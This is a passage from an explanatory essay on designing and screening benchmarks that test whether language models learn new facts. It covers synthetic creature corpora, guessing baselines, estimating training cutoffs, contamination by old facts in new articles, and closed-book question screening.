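where the sum runs over the facts in the article and c is the number of articles already chosen that mention that fact. An article with five facts that each have 199 mentions scores 5/200, or 0.025. An article with a single fact that has only four mentions scores 1/5, or 0.2, and is much more likely to enter the sample. The result is about 200 supporting articles per question. The program then adds one wiki entry for each of the 120 rarely described creatures, choosing entries that cover all of the creature's attributes.

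### One creature, from numbers to questions

Boreling is the first stage of a line that continues with Borelash and Borastat. The program gave it the ice type, no second type, the ability Berserk and the move Powder Snow. It has 69 hit points, 60 attack, 63 defence, 67 special attack, 68 special defence and 40 speed, for a total of 367. It is 12 metres tall and weighs 52 pounds. No real animal could have those proportions, but this is harmless in a test of recall, and a model can't use common sense to work out the answer.

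One of the wiki entries on Boreling contains nearly all of this in four sentences. A journal note includes less, and its narrator reasons that Berserk takes effect only when Boreling has lost most of its hit points, and so worries that 63 defence and 68 special defence may not be enough for a creature with only 40 speed. In an evolution log, attack rises from 60 in Boreling to 89 in Borelash and 125 in Borastat. Articles like these require a model to learn the same number in several contexts.

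The fourth example, which compares Boreling with a creature called Aerofir, shows a weakness in the support counts. The attached list has five attributes for Boreling: hit points, attack, defence, speed and base stat total. The text gives exact values only for hit points and speed. It puts attack and defence "in the 60s" and says Aerofir has the higher total, without giving either number. A model that read only this article could not answer a question about Boreling's attack, yet the article counts as support for one. Comparisons make up half of the smallest corpus, so the number of articles that state a given statistic may be well below 200. The frequency also varies between creatures. In the full corpus, the lists record 1,002 mentions of attack for one creature and 2,374 for another. Designers can set frequency exactly when they fill in templates, but only roughly when a language model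 writes the text.

The questions come from templates. For example, "What is the classification of Boreling?" has the answer "Frost Geminon", and "What are the types of Boreling?" has the answer "ice". Each question comes with the numbers of its supporting articles. The program splits each creature's questions about equally between a validation set, which evaluators use to choose the best point in training, and the final test set.

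### What a guess would score

Because the designer knows how a program drew the facts, it is possible to calculate what a model could score without knowing any creature. The best strategy for such a model is to give the most common value every time. If value *a* occurs with probability p(a), this strategy is right with probability

max p(a).

The accuracy expected from guessing without knowledge is the counterpart of the "no knowledge" loss that Zucchet and colleagues calculate from entropy. For a primary type, it is 1/18, or 5.6%. For a bell-shaped statistic, the best guess is the mean, where the curve has a height of 1/(σ√(2π)). Since each whole number covers a width of one, this height is also roughly the probability that the guess is right. With a standard deviation (σ) of 25, it is 1/62.7, or 1.6%.

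| Attribute | Best constant guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Primary type | Any type | 1/18, or 5.6% |
| Complete list of types | Any single type | About 2.6% |
| Ability, from K options | Any ability | 1/K, or 0.4% if K = 250 |
| First-stage battle statistic | The mean | 1/(σ√(2π)), or 1.6% if σ = 25 |
| First-stage base stat total | The mean | About 0.65% if σ = 25 for all six statistics |
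| First-stage height or weight | The smallest value | 1 − e^(−1/μ), or 9.5% if μ = 10 and 0.5% if μ = 200 |

The values of K, σ and μ in the table are only examples. The figure for the complete list of types is lower than 1/18 because a correct answer must include all of a creature's types. Under the sampling rules, about 47% of creatures should have only one type, so a random guess of a single type has a 0.47/18, or 2.6%, chance of being correct. The base stat total is harder to guess than a single statistic because the sum of six independent draws has a standard deviation √6 times that of one draw.

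Actual baselines are about this low. Before training on the corpus, the two Gemma models that Liu and colleagues tested, with one and four billion weights, answered 1.0% and 1.1% of the questions correctly. At that stage a model doesn't know the mean of each statistic, so it can easily score below the figures in the table. Training teaches it the means, and it can then reach those figures without having learned anything about a particular creature. A rise of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the facts.

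A model could also do better than the table suggests. Gemini wrote the names after the program had drawn the types, and many of the names hint at the type. Boreling, which resembles "boreal", is an ice creature. Phantatch is a ghost, and Caelumin, from the Latin for sky, can fly. A model that picks up these hints will guess the primary type correctly more than once in 18 tries. A designer could prevent this by assigning the names at random.

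The facts about a line also depend on one another, unlike those in the biographies. The base stat total is the sum of the six statistics. The ratios between stages reveal even more, because the program chooses the ratio for each statistic from only two or three values, 0.1 apart. A model that had learned Boreling's attack and the usual ratios would have at least one chance in three of guessing Borelash's attack. A small model probably doesn't do this arithmetic while answering, but an evaluator can check whether it gets later stages right more often when it knows the first.

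On multiple-choice questions, a model that doesn't know the facts can still beat chance if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Guessing among four options should give 25%, but one Llama model started at about 31% on FictionalQA. Its wrong options are answers to other questions. A small model was supposed to pick ones with a similar grammatical form, but it often failed. "Western and Eastern" is an option in almost a third of the questions, including some whose answer is a person's name. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released a second version, in which a newer model writes wrong options for each question.

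New News has the opposite bias. Park and colleagues usually included a wrong option that a model would choose if it had not seen the news. One item reports that an invented runner, Andres Patel, ran 100 metres in 9.50 seconds, and the question about the world's fastest man includes Usain Bolt as an option. A model trained on the real record but not the invented one will choose Bolt every time, so its baseline can be well below 25%. Training may raise the score partly because the model stops choosing the old answer and picks at random among the others, even if it hasn't fully learned the new one.

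### Names that already exist

An invented character may share a name with a real person. One FictionalQA question asks who left instructions for building a steeple, and the answer, William Linton, is also the name of a nineteenth-century English landscape painter. A shared name rarely helps the model guess the answer, because the real person's life is unrelated to the invented story. More often it makes the test harder, because the model already associates other facts with the name. For example, when asked for the invented person's birthplace, the model may give the real person's.

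Two entities in a corpus can also share a name, which leaves a question with two correct answers. PhantomWiki can form 15 million full names. A world of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, so if the program drew names independently and with equal probability, about three pairs would share a name on average. Gong and colleagues therefore require unique names in their experiments. GEMINON has the same rule, but Liu and colleagues do not describe checking its names against real ones.

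Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, checked for real topics when building FakeWiki, a corpus for testing whether a model's answer can be traced to the document it was learned from. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles on topics that should not exist, and removed near-duplicates. They then gave a language model each title and asked it to say, yes or no, whether the title named a real person, event, concept or other entity documented in books, news or similar sources. They discarded the article if the model said yes. The final corpus has 3,537 articles.

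The check is easy to run, but it can only catch names that the checking model can identify. The name of an obscure village or a small company will probably pass as invented. This may not matter if the tested model can't identify the name either, but a larger or newer model might. The check also covers only the title, so an article about an invented treaty could pass even if it named a real minister as the signatory. A designer could extract every name from the article and check each one, or search for the names in a large public collection of web text, which would also find those that no model can identify.

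Asking the questions closed-book, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did, reveals invented facts that are true or easy to guess. But it doesn't reveal when an invented person shares a name with a real person whose life is different, because an answer about the real person would be marked wrong and the question would stay in the test.

An invented fact can also turn out to be true. One of the hypothetical events in New News is that Donald Trump launched a cryptocurrency called $TRUMP on the Solana network. Trump did this in January 2025, before the paper came out. Park and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 models, which date from 2024, so the event was still new to the models. A model trained on news from 2025 could answer the question without seeing the dataset. Asking Qwen 2.5 whether the coin existed would not have revealed the problem, because the model predates the coin. A web search on the day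 of writing would have found it.

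## Whether a fact published after the cutoff is new to the model

The $TRUMP question was new to the Qwen 2.5 models because they are older than the coin. Evaluators who test with real news apply the same reasoning to every question, assuming that a model cannot have learned what an article reports if the article came out after the cutoff. This assumption can fail if the model trained on later text than its developer's date suggests, or if a new article reports an old fact. Choosing later articles helps with an unreliable cutoff but not with old facts.

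### Estimating where a model's knowledge ends

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs by measuring how well a model predicts versions of the same text from different dates. Their measure was perplexity. If a text has n tokens and the model gives the i-th token probability pᵢ, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is usually lower on text the model has trained on, or on close copies of it.

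Wikipedia suits this method because it keeps every past version of its articles. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and collected a monthly version of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results for each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Since the articles cover the same subjects every month, the differences in perplexity between months come from the edits.

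The method gave the right answer for models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times, and perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama, a later model, was trained on a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

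Most of the old versions came from Common Crawl. A 2023 crawl includes sites that copied a Wikipedia article years earlier and never updated it. The developers of another model, Falcon, excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but copies on other sites remained. Duplicate filters missed some copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. A model may therefore train on many old versions of an article and only one new version.

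The lowest point of the RedPajama curve shows which versions dominate the training data, but the model may also have seen much later ones. RedPajama trained on the March 2023 copy, so it may well know facts from 2022. A test designer who took 2019 as the boundary could fill a test with facts from the model's training data.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the size of this error. They compared the perplexity estimates for 13 models with the dates on which the models' training data ended. The estimates were too early for every model, by 2.71 years on average. Their own method gives a model the words "In 2019 there", with a range of different years, and compares the probabilities of past verbs such as "was" with those of present and future ones such as "is" and "will". The estimate is the first year in which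 the present and future verbs are more likely. It was wrong by 0.85 years on average. That is much better, but an error of ten months is still large for a test built from a single month of news.

*LLMLagBench* uses questions about dated events instead. Its designers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions and chose 1,713 of them by hand, or about seven for each week. Another prompt to the same model grades each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it agrees with the reference answer. With the scores in order of event date, the task is to find the dates at which the average drops. This is harder than it sounds, because even a well-informed model gets some questions wrong. The designers use an algorithm called PELT, which divides the sequence into segments so as to minimise

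Σ C(segment) + βm.

Here C measures how much the scores vary within a segment, m is the number of change points between segments, and β is a penalty for each change point. Without the penalty, the algorithm would add a change point for almost every run of lucky or unlucky answers. It doesn't require the number of change points in advance.

Grok 4's average is 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff xAI states, and then falls in two steps about six weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4's average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. The average for Google's Gemma 3 27B also drops twice, in February 2023 and May 2024. LLMLagBench calls these partial cutoffs and suggests that they may reflect separate stages of training, such as a main stage with data up to early 2023 and a smaller update later.

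Eleven of the models, from nine developers, have their first drop within the same week or so of February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all ended a stage of training then. The questions may become harder instead, or the web data that all the companies draw on may contain less about later events. In either case, the first drop doesn't mark the end of a model's knowledge, since Claude Sonnet 4 still earned almost half of the available marks for the following 22 months, so an evaluator should use the last change point.

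The estimate also depends on how much a model retains. Google states the same cutoff, August 2024, for the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The 27B model's score last drops in May 2024, while the 4B model's drops only once, in January 2024. The 4B model averaged only 0.36 before that drop. A small model may have trained on the same late events but retained too few of them to affect its average.

A test of new facts can give misleading results if the model knows about events after its stated cutoff. Such models seem to be uncommon. Of the 23 models in LLMLagBench with a stated cutoff, only three have their last change point in a later month. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is seven months late, in April 2022 instead of September 2021, and those of Grok 3 and Grok 4 are one or two months late. However, a change point only marks a drop in the average, so a model may still know a few prominent events from after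 it, for example from text its developer used to train it to follow instructions.

### Old facts in new articles

Even when the cutoff is known exactly, articles published after it can report older facts that the model may have already seen. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, studied this problem in benchmarks for automated fact-checking, where a model searches the web and decides whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle with the evidence. They collected 901 English claims published in the last three months of 2025, along with professional fact-checkers' articles assessing them. They tested six models. Four have stated cutoffs, the latest in August 2025, so by date alone every claim should have been new to those four.

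The researchers first asked each model to write its own fact-checking article about each claim from memory. GPT-4o-Mini, an older OpenAI model, then extracted the separate pieces of evidence from this article and from the human one. An algorithm paired the two sets of evidence, using each piece at most once, to make the total similarity as high as possible. The score for a claim is

s = (1/|E|) max Σ f(ẽ, e),

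where E is the human evidence, f is the similarity of two pieces, and the sum runs over the pairs. If the human article has four pieces of evidence and their best matches have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 2.4/4, or 0.6.

They calculated the score with three measures of similarity: METEOR, which compares words, and two others that compare embeddings. A claim counted as potentially contaminated for a model if it scored at least 0.25 with METEOR and at least 0.6 with both embedding measures. Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims met all three conditions, depending on the model.

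| Model | Stated cutoff | Claims flagged | Macro-F1 on flagged claims | Macro-F1 on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | 17.09% | 57.68% | 52.81% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | October 2023 | 22.97% | 56.41% | 46.82% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | January 2025 | 22.86% | 61.07% | 52.50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | January 2025 | 20.09% | 61.22% | 49.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Unknown | 20.31% | 54.79% | 52.57% |
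| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Unknown | 29.30% | 57.48% | 47.16% |

A Qwen model with an unknown cutoff has the highest share, but it may have been trained on text from late 2025. Among the four models with stated cutoffs, the highest share is 22.97%.

Some claims that were circulating in late 2025 could be checked only with evidence that was already years old. On 25 December 2025, fact-checkers examined a claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough had done this in 2022. Another claim, from November 2025, was that Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 requiring emergency rooms to treat anyone regardless of immigration status. A third was that UK residents over 60 could get a free television licence for life, which contradicts rules in place since 2020.

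To test whether this affects results, the researchers gave each model web search and had it judge all the claims. They measured performance with Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of claims deserving the verdict that receive it. Every model did better on its flagged claims than on the rest, and Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest difference, 11.34 points. It also had the highest Macro-F1 of the six models on flagged claims, while GPT-5.2 had the highest on the others.

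The models also searched differently on flagged claims. The Qwen model switched to a new aspect of the topic an average of 0.89 times per flagged claim, compared with 1.24 times on the others. This fits the idea that relevant knowledge helps a model choose what to search for from the start.

The 11.34 points are the difference between two groups of claims, and the effect on the whole benchmark is smaller. Removing the flagged claims lowers accuracy by their share of the total multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups. For the Qwen model, which has the largest effect, the drop is 0.293 × 10.88, or 3.2 points. Part of the difference may also be unrelated to memory. A law from 1986 has been on many web pages for decades, so evidence about it is easier to find with a search engine as well as easier to recall.

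The flags are uncertain. Two people with training in journalism or fact-checking labelled 180 of the claims by hand, and the two embedding measures matched their labels 75.6% and 82.2% of the time. He and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold because it gave the best agreement on those same 180 claims, so agreement on other claims may be lower. Requiring all three measures to agree should remove some false alarms but may miss real cases.

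Other results suggest that the score measures more than old knowledge. More claims were flagged for GPT-4o-Mini, which has the oldest stated cutoff, than for GPT-5.2, whose data runs almost two years later. A model that writes more statements can score higher because the matching algorithm has more to choose from. On 491 claims from October 2020 or earlier, which could have been in all six models' training data, the average embedding scores were only 6 to 11 points higher than on the new claims. Two texts about the same subject will be somewhat similar even if the writer of one didn't know the facts in the other.

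A model can also know the background to a claim without knowing whether the claim is true. One of the flagged claims was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. According to both articles, senators must be at least 30 and Trump, born in March 2006, would be too young. A model can work this out from old facts, but they don't show whether he announced a run in November 2025, because people sometimes announce campaigns for offices they can't hold. The share of flagged claims is therefore best read as the share with plenty of familiar background. The walrus and the 1986 law are stronger evidence against relying on publication dates, because in those cases the old fact settles the claim.

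### A cricket question that passed every check

A question in the NEWS track has a simpler version of the same problem. The question is who chaired the Pakistan Cricket Board as of September 2025. The answer is Mohsin Naqvi, and Liu and colleagues counted 463 articles that support it. But Naqvi became chairman on 6 February 2024, nineteen months before those articles appeared.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the questions and answered them closed-book, has a stated cutoff of January 2025, eleven months after Naqvi took office. The Gemma 3 models that Liu and colleagues trained on the corpus have a stated cutoff of August 2024, six months after. So this is not a post-cutoff fact for any of these models.

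It still passed every check. The articles were from September 2025, the question included a date and was clear without its source, and Gemini got it wrong. Gemini answered Ramiz Raja, who left the post in December 2022, two years before Gemini's cutoff. Two other people were chairman between Raja and Naqvi. The imbalance that Cheng and colleagues found in web data may partly explain the error, if the training data contained much more text from Raja's time in the post. The wrong answer hid the age of the fact, and so did the words "as of September 2025", which date the question but not Naqvi's appointment.

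The question could still be useful for a model that does not know the answer. LLMLagBench puts the end of Gemma 3 4B's knowledge in January 2024, just before Naqvi took office, so the model may well not have learned that he became chairman. This is less certain for Gemma 3 27B, whose last drop is in May 2024. Gemini's wrong answer doesn't show whether Gemma knows the fact. If Gemma already knows it, or has partly forgotten it, a correct answer after training is weak evidence that it learned the fact from the articles.

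A better question would have asked about the presidency of the Asian Cricket Council, which runs the Asia Cup. Naqvi also took that post, on 3 April 2025, after the cutoffs of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3, so the fact should be new to both models. The question about the match referee on 14 September 2025 is sound for the same reason. In general, questions about a single event are safer than questions about who holds a position or what a rule is, since the officeholder or rule may have been the same for years.

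### Dating the fact instead of the article

An evaluator can avoid the problem by checking when each fact first became public. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, did something close to this for 25 tasks in which an AI agent tries to reproduce the findings of biomedical studies. They began with 404,019 records that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, first made public between July and September 2026. Because researchers often post a preprint, an early version of a paper, months before a journal publishes it, the team looked for each paper's earliest appearance on preprint servers, on journal websites and in print. They dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. They also found that dates in databases are unreliable. For example, a record with no day or month may appear under 1 January.

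A paper is easier to date than a fact because it has a title and authors to search for. For news, an evaluator could run the NEWS track's open-book check on articles from before the cutoff. If an article from 2024 leads a model to answer "Mohsin Naqvi", the fact is too old. Finding no such article is weaker evidence, since the archive may be incomplete.

Another option is to ask only about facts that changed after the cutoff, as Wu and colleagues do with Wikidata. This would have excluded Naqvi's chairmanship, because nobody had replaced him by September 2025. But a change may be public before its recorded date, because organisations often announce an appointment weeks before it takes effect. A model with a cutoff between the two dates could already know the new name.

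Leaving a margin between the stated cutoff and the facts tested guards against a cutoff that is stated too early. The longest overrun in LLMLagBench is seven months, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most models would need no margin. The NEWS track's margin for Gemma 3 is about a year, so a mistaken cutoff is an unlikely source of error. But the Naqvi question shows that a test can include old facts even with a year's margin.

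Margins also reduce the number of questions available. Claude Fable 5.1's stated cutoff is June 2026, so with a margin of seven months, an evaluator could not test it on anything published before February 2027. BioStudyBench has almost no margin for its newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, whose cutoff is also June 2026. It has a margin of at least nine months for Qwen3.8 27B, whose cutoff is September 2025. Li and colleagues warn that neither cutoffs nor publication dates can rule out that the material appeared in some part of a model's training. When margins differ this much within a comparison, that risk is greatest for the newest models.

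### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

When new facts are scarce, researchers could use old ones if models could follow an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before all nine models' cutoffs, and the outcomes of the other 276 only after them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets.

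Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two sets overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. They suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress, and news tests tend to cover such events.

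Human forecasters found the two sets of questions about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so the remaining gap probably didn't arise because the later questions were harder. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which they treat as before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so DeepSeek's earlier advantage probably came from training data that included the outcomes.

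Sometimes the leak was obvious from the model's reasoning. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, its reasoning mentioned that Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments had ratified an application, and it gave a probability of 100%. But among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, even though these models had a larger gap than the others. An evaluator therefore can't check that the instruction has worked by reading what the model writes.

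A result from van Adrichem and colleagues helps explain why. Telling models that it was a different year changed their answer to a direct question about the year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their choice of verb tense in only 1.7%. The instruction had little effect on the habits the models had learned from years of text.

Telling a model to ignore recent information would distort the gain measured in a test of learning. Suppose an evaluator tells a model to ignore everything after 2023 and asks who chairs the Pakistan Cricket Board. The model may give an older name even though its weights contain the right one. If it does, the baseline will be too low. If the evaluator then trains the model on the September articles and asks again without the instruction, the score will rise even if the model learned nothing from them.

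## Screening out questions that a model already answers

Neither a publication date nor an instruction to ignore recent knowledge guarantees that a fact is new to a model. Many evaluators therefore ask the model the questions closed-book before training it on the corpus, and drop any it answers correctly. This removes them whether the model had seen later text, already knew an old fact or guessed.

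Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 39.7% of the NEWS track's 4,468 questions, or about 1,770, without an article, which is the main reason only 2,604 remained. Liu and colleagues attribute such answers to prior associations and plausible inference, as with Netflix and the Emmy party. Some questions may also have asked about facts from before the cutoff, and one answer per question isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

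Guessing is easier still when the question comes with options. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used 200 four-option questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, and added a fifth option for not having enough information. Without web search, five commercial models answered 19% to 39% of the questions correctly. They often declined to answer, but when they picked one of the four options, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. One question asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November. Indian markets usually quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram, so a model could work out the answer from the unit.

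### Who answers, and how many times

Screening rules differ in which model answers and how many attempts it gets. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini one attempt at each question and had it judge whether its own answer matched the key. They then trained Gemma 3 models, so the screening model was not one of those tested.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a much stricter rule in *LUMOS*, which compares what models say about facts inside and outside their training data. They chose the OLMo 2 family of models because its training data is public. For the facts outside that data, they took four-option questions about events after 25 March 2025 from RealTime QA, a news quiz, and from Wikipedia articles on current events. They rewrote each question without its options and gave models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights eleven attempts each at answering it. They removed a question if any of the 33 attempts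 was correct.

In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind WikiDYK, train a model on 100 successive batches of questions and answers and measure how much it remembers at the end. One of their datasets, Real-QA, has 5,000 questions from ten public collections, many of which a model has probably seen. A fact that the model already knew would look like one it had learned and retained. They therefore sample five answers to each question from the model under test, Qwen3-4B-Base, and drop the question if any of the five contains an accepted answer. They treat five failures as a sign that the model is less familiar with the fact, not as proof that it lacks the knowledge.

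Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer FictionalQA's questions with and without the source document. Its "blind" answers, given without the document, show whether a model could answer a question without the text. Its "informed" answers, given with the document in the prompt, show whether the text contains enough information to answer the question, which closed-book attempts can't test.

| Test | Screening model | Closed-book attempts |
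|---|---|---|
| NEWS, from Liu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, not under test | 1 |
| Recent events, from Ye and colleagues | Three OLMo 2 models, all under test | 11 each |
| Real-QA, from Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, under test | 5 |
| FictionalQA, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues | GPT-4o, which also wrote the questions | 1, plus 1 with the document |

The number of attempts matters because models don't always give the same answer twice. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested whether models know that Vietnam redrew its provinces in 2025. They asked four models the same 80 questions three times and sorted the answers by whether they gave the new province, the old one, both or neither. Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers fell into the same category all three times for only 56% of the questions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was more consistent, at 80% or more. With a model like Sonnet,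 a second round of screening might drop quite different questions from the first.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

A simple model shows how much guessing survives. Suppose that each question has its own probability p of a correct answer on any one attempt, and that p varies across the test according to a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1).

The mean of p is a/(a + b). A question survives k attempts only if the model fails every time, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the density by this probability gives

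p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+k−1),

which is another Beta distribution, with b + k in place of b. The mean among the surviving questions is therefore

a/(a + b + k).

This is the accuracy to expect if the same model tries the surviving questions again without having learned anything new. The NEWS result suggests a mean of 0.397 before screening. If a + b is set to 1, then a is 0.397, and the model answers most questions correctly either nearly always or nearly never.

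| Failed attempts | Questions kept | Expected accuracy on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 39.7% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 34.8% | 6.6% |
| 11 | 25.8% | 3.3% |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any of the four tests. They assume independent attempts by the same model, so the 33 attempts by three OLMo 2 models don't correspond to k = 33. They also don't apply to a model that always gives its most likely answer, because its second attempt would repeat the first.

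The choice of a + b also makes a large difference. A larger sum means the questions are closer in difficulty, so failing one is weaker evidence that the model will fail it again. With a sum of 10, expected accuracy would still be 36.1% after one failure and 18.9% after eleven. With a sum of 0.1, it would be 3.6% after one failure. Estimating the sum requires a second attempt at the questions that survived the first. If Gemini got about a fifth of those 2,604 questions right the second time, a sum of 1 would be about right.

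### A gain without learning

An evaluator who has seen a model fail every question in the test might record its baseline as zero. In the illustration with one attempt, the model would then score 19.9% on the next try and appear to have gained almost 20 points, even if the training text had nothing to do with the questions. If training taught it half of the facts and it guessed the rest at the old rate, it would score about 60%. The evaluator would report a gain of 60 points, but testing the model again before training to get a new baseline would reduce the gain to 40.

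Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The model failed some of the questions by chance and may answer them correctly when asked again. Making its answers deterministic only delays the problem until training changes the weights. Some questions on which the model was nearly undecided will then change from wrong to right. Others will change from right to wrong, but screening has already removed those from the test.

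Kirchenbauer and colleagues published counts that show the effect in a real experiment. They tested a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights on 1,984 four-option questions about events, before and after training it on text about those events. It got 633 right before training and 899 afterwards, so accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3%, a gain of 13.4 points. Of the 1,351 questions it had got wrong, it later answered 357 correctly, or 26.4%. An evaluator who had dropped the 633 questions the model already answered correctly and assumed a baseline of zero would have reported a gain of 26.4 points, about twice the real one.

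Part of that difference is harmless, because the model had no room to improve on questions it already answered correctly. The normalised gain, which allows for this, is 19.7%. The remaining 6.7 points arise because the screened test would have left out the 91 questions that went from right to wrong. A result of 26.4% on failed questions would also, by itself, be weak evidence of learning, since a model choosing again at random from four options would get 25% right. (This model kept 85.6% of its earlier correct answers, so it wasn't choosing at random.) For events left out of the training text, the corresponding figure was 25.0%.

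The false gain shrinks with more attempts, and it seems to be small for Real-QA. Zhang and colleagues measure retention by accuracy, so a lucky guess would count as a memory. But after ordinary training on all 100 batches in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, accuracy averaged only 1.2% across their three datasets, so it can't have been higher than 3.6% on Real-QA. The training may have damaged the model's ability to guess as well as its memory, so this isn't a clean measurement of guessing.

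Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the Gemma models' baselines separately on the questions that remained after screening. On those with at least 200 supporting articles, the models scored 9.6% and 14.1%, well above zero, even though Gemini had failed all of them.

### Hard, odd and wrongly keyed questions

A fresh baseline removes the false gain but doesn't make the remaining questions typical. Screening keeps the questions that models fail, and models fail some because the fact is obscure and others because the question is bad. Ye and colleagues warn that their screened set may not represent recent events in general. They use it for their main analysis and publish results for the unscreened questions in an appendix, so readers can see what screening changed.

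| OLMo 2 model | Current events, unscreened | Current events, screened | RealTime QA, unscreened | RealTime QA, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 47.5% | 32.9% | 24.6% | 33.9% |
| 13B | 52.6% | 36.4% | 32.0% | 38.2% |
| 32B | 60.5% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 43.6% |

Screening lowered accuracy on current events by 15 to 17 points, which widens the accuracy gap between facts inside and outside the training data, one of the paper's main results. The largest model scored 80.2% on questions drawn from web text in its training data, so the gap is 36 points with screening and 20 without. Ye and colleagues also report that models' ability to tell whether their own answers are right falls to about chance on facts outside the training data. For the largest model, the figure is 79.7% on the web questions, compared with 53.5% on current events with screening and 64.3% without. The ability drops even without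 screening, but screening accounts for a good part of the reported drop.

The screened scores are also well above the 25% expected from random choice, even though the same models had failed each question eleven times. The screening used open questions but the scores come from multiple-choice ones, and a model that can't produce a name may still recognise it in a list or rule out the alternatives. An evaluator who wants a baseline near chance should therefore screen in the same format as the final test.

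RealTime QA moved in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain by screening. If screening only removed questions that a model had answered, the removed questions must have had below-average scores. The 7B model, when given options, would then have done worse on questions that at least one of the three models had answered without options than on questions that all three had failed. The average probability that the 7B model gave to the correct answer also rises, from 8.5% to 28.2%. The two versions probably differ in some other way, perhaps in how or when the questions were collected. The same could be true of the current events questions, although all three models' scores on those changed in the expected direction and by similar amounts.

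Screening raises the share of bad questions because they nearly always pass the filter. Suppose that 3% of the original NEWS questions had a wrong answer in the key. Gemini would hardly ever match the wrong answer, so the filter would keep nearly all of these questions while removing 39.7% of the total. Their share would rise to about 5%. With a filter as strict as the eleven-attempt one in the illustration, it would rise to almost 12%.

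Unclear questions pass the screening for the same reason. One in FictionalQA asks what "the diary" became a symbol of, without saying which diary. No model could answer this without the document, so the question passes a blind test. The answer marked correct is "shared suffering", but another option is "shared suffering and humanity", so even a model that had learned the story might get the question wrong.

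Real-QA has a similar weakness. Half of its questions were originally multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues removed the options so that the model had to produce the answer itself. A question that begins "Which of the following" may then have dozens of reasonable answers. When the model doesn't give the one in the answer key, the filter keeps the question. This does little harm in their experiment, because the model trains on the same questions and answers it must later repeat. But in a test of facts learned from documents, some of these questions would be impossible to answer.

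An informed attempt at the question, like the open-book check in the NEWS track, catches many of these defects. Liu and colleagues also save the closed-book answer from Gemini that was marked wrong with each surviving question, so anyone can look for cases where Gemini was right and the answer key was wrong.

### Models that know the answer and give the old one

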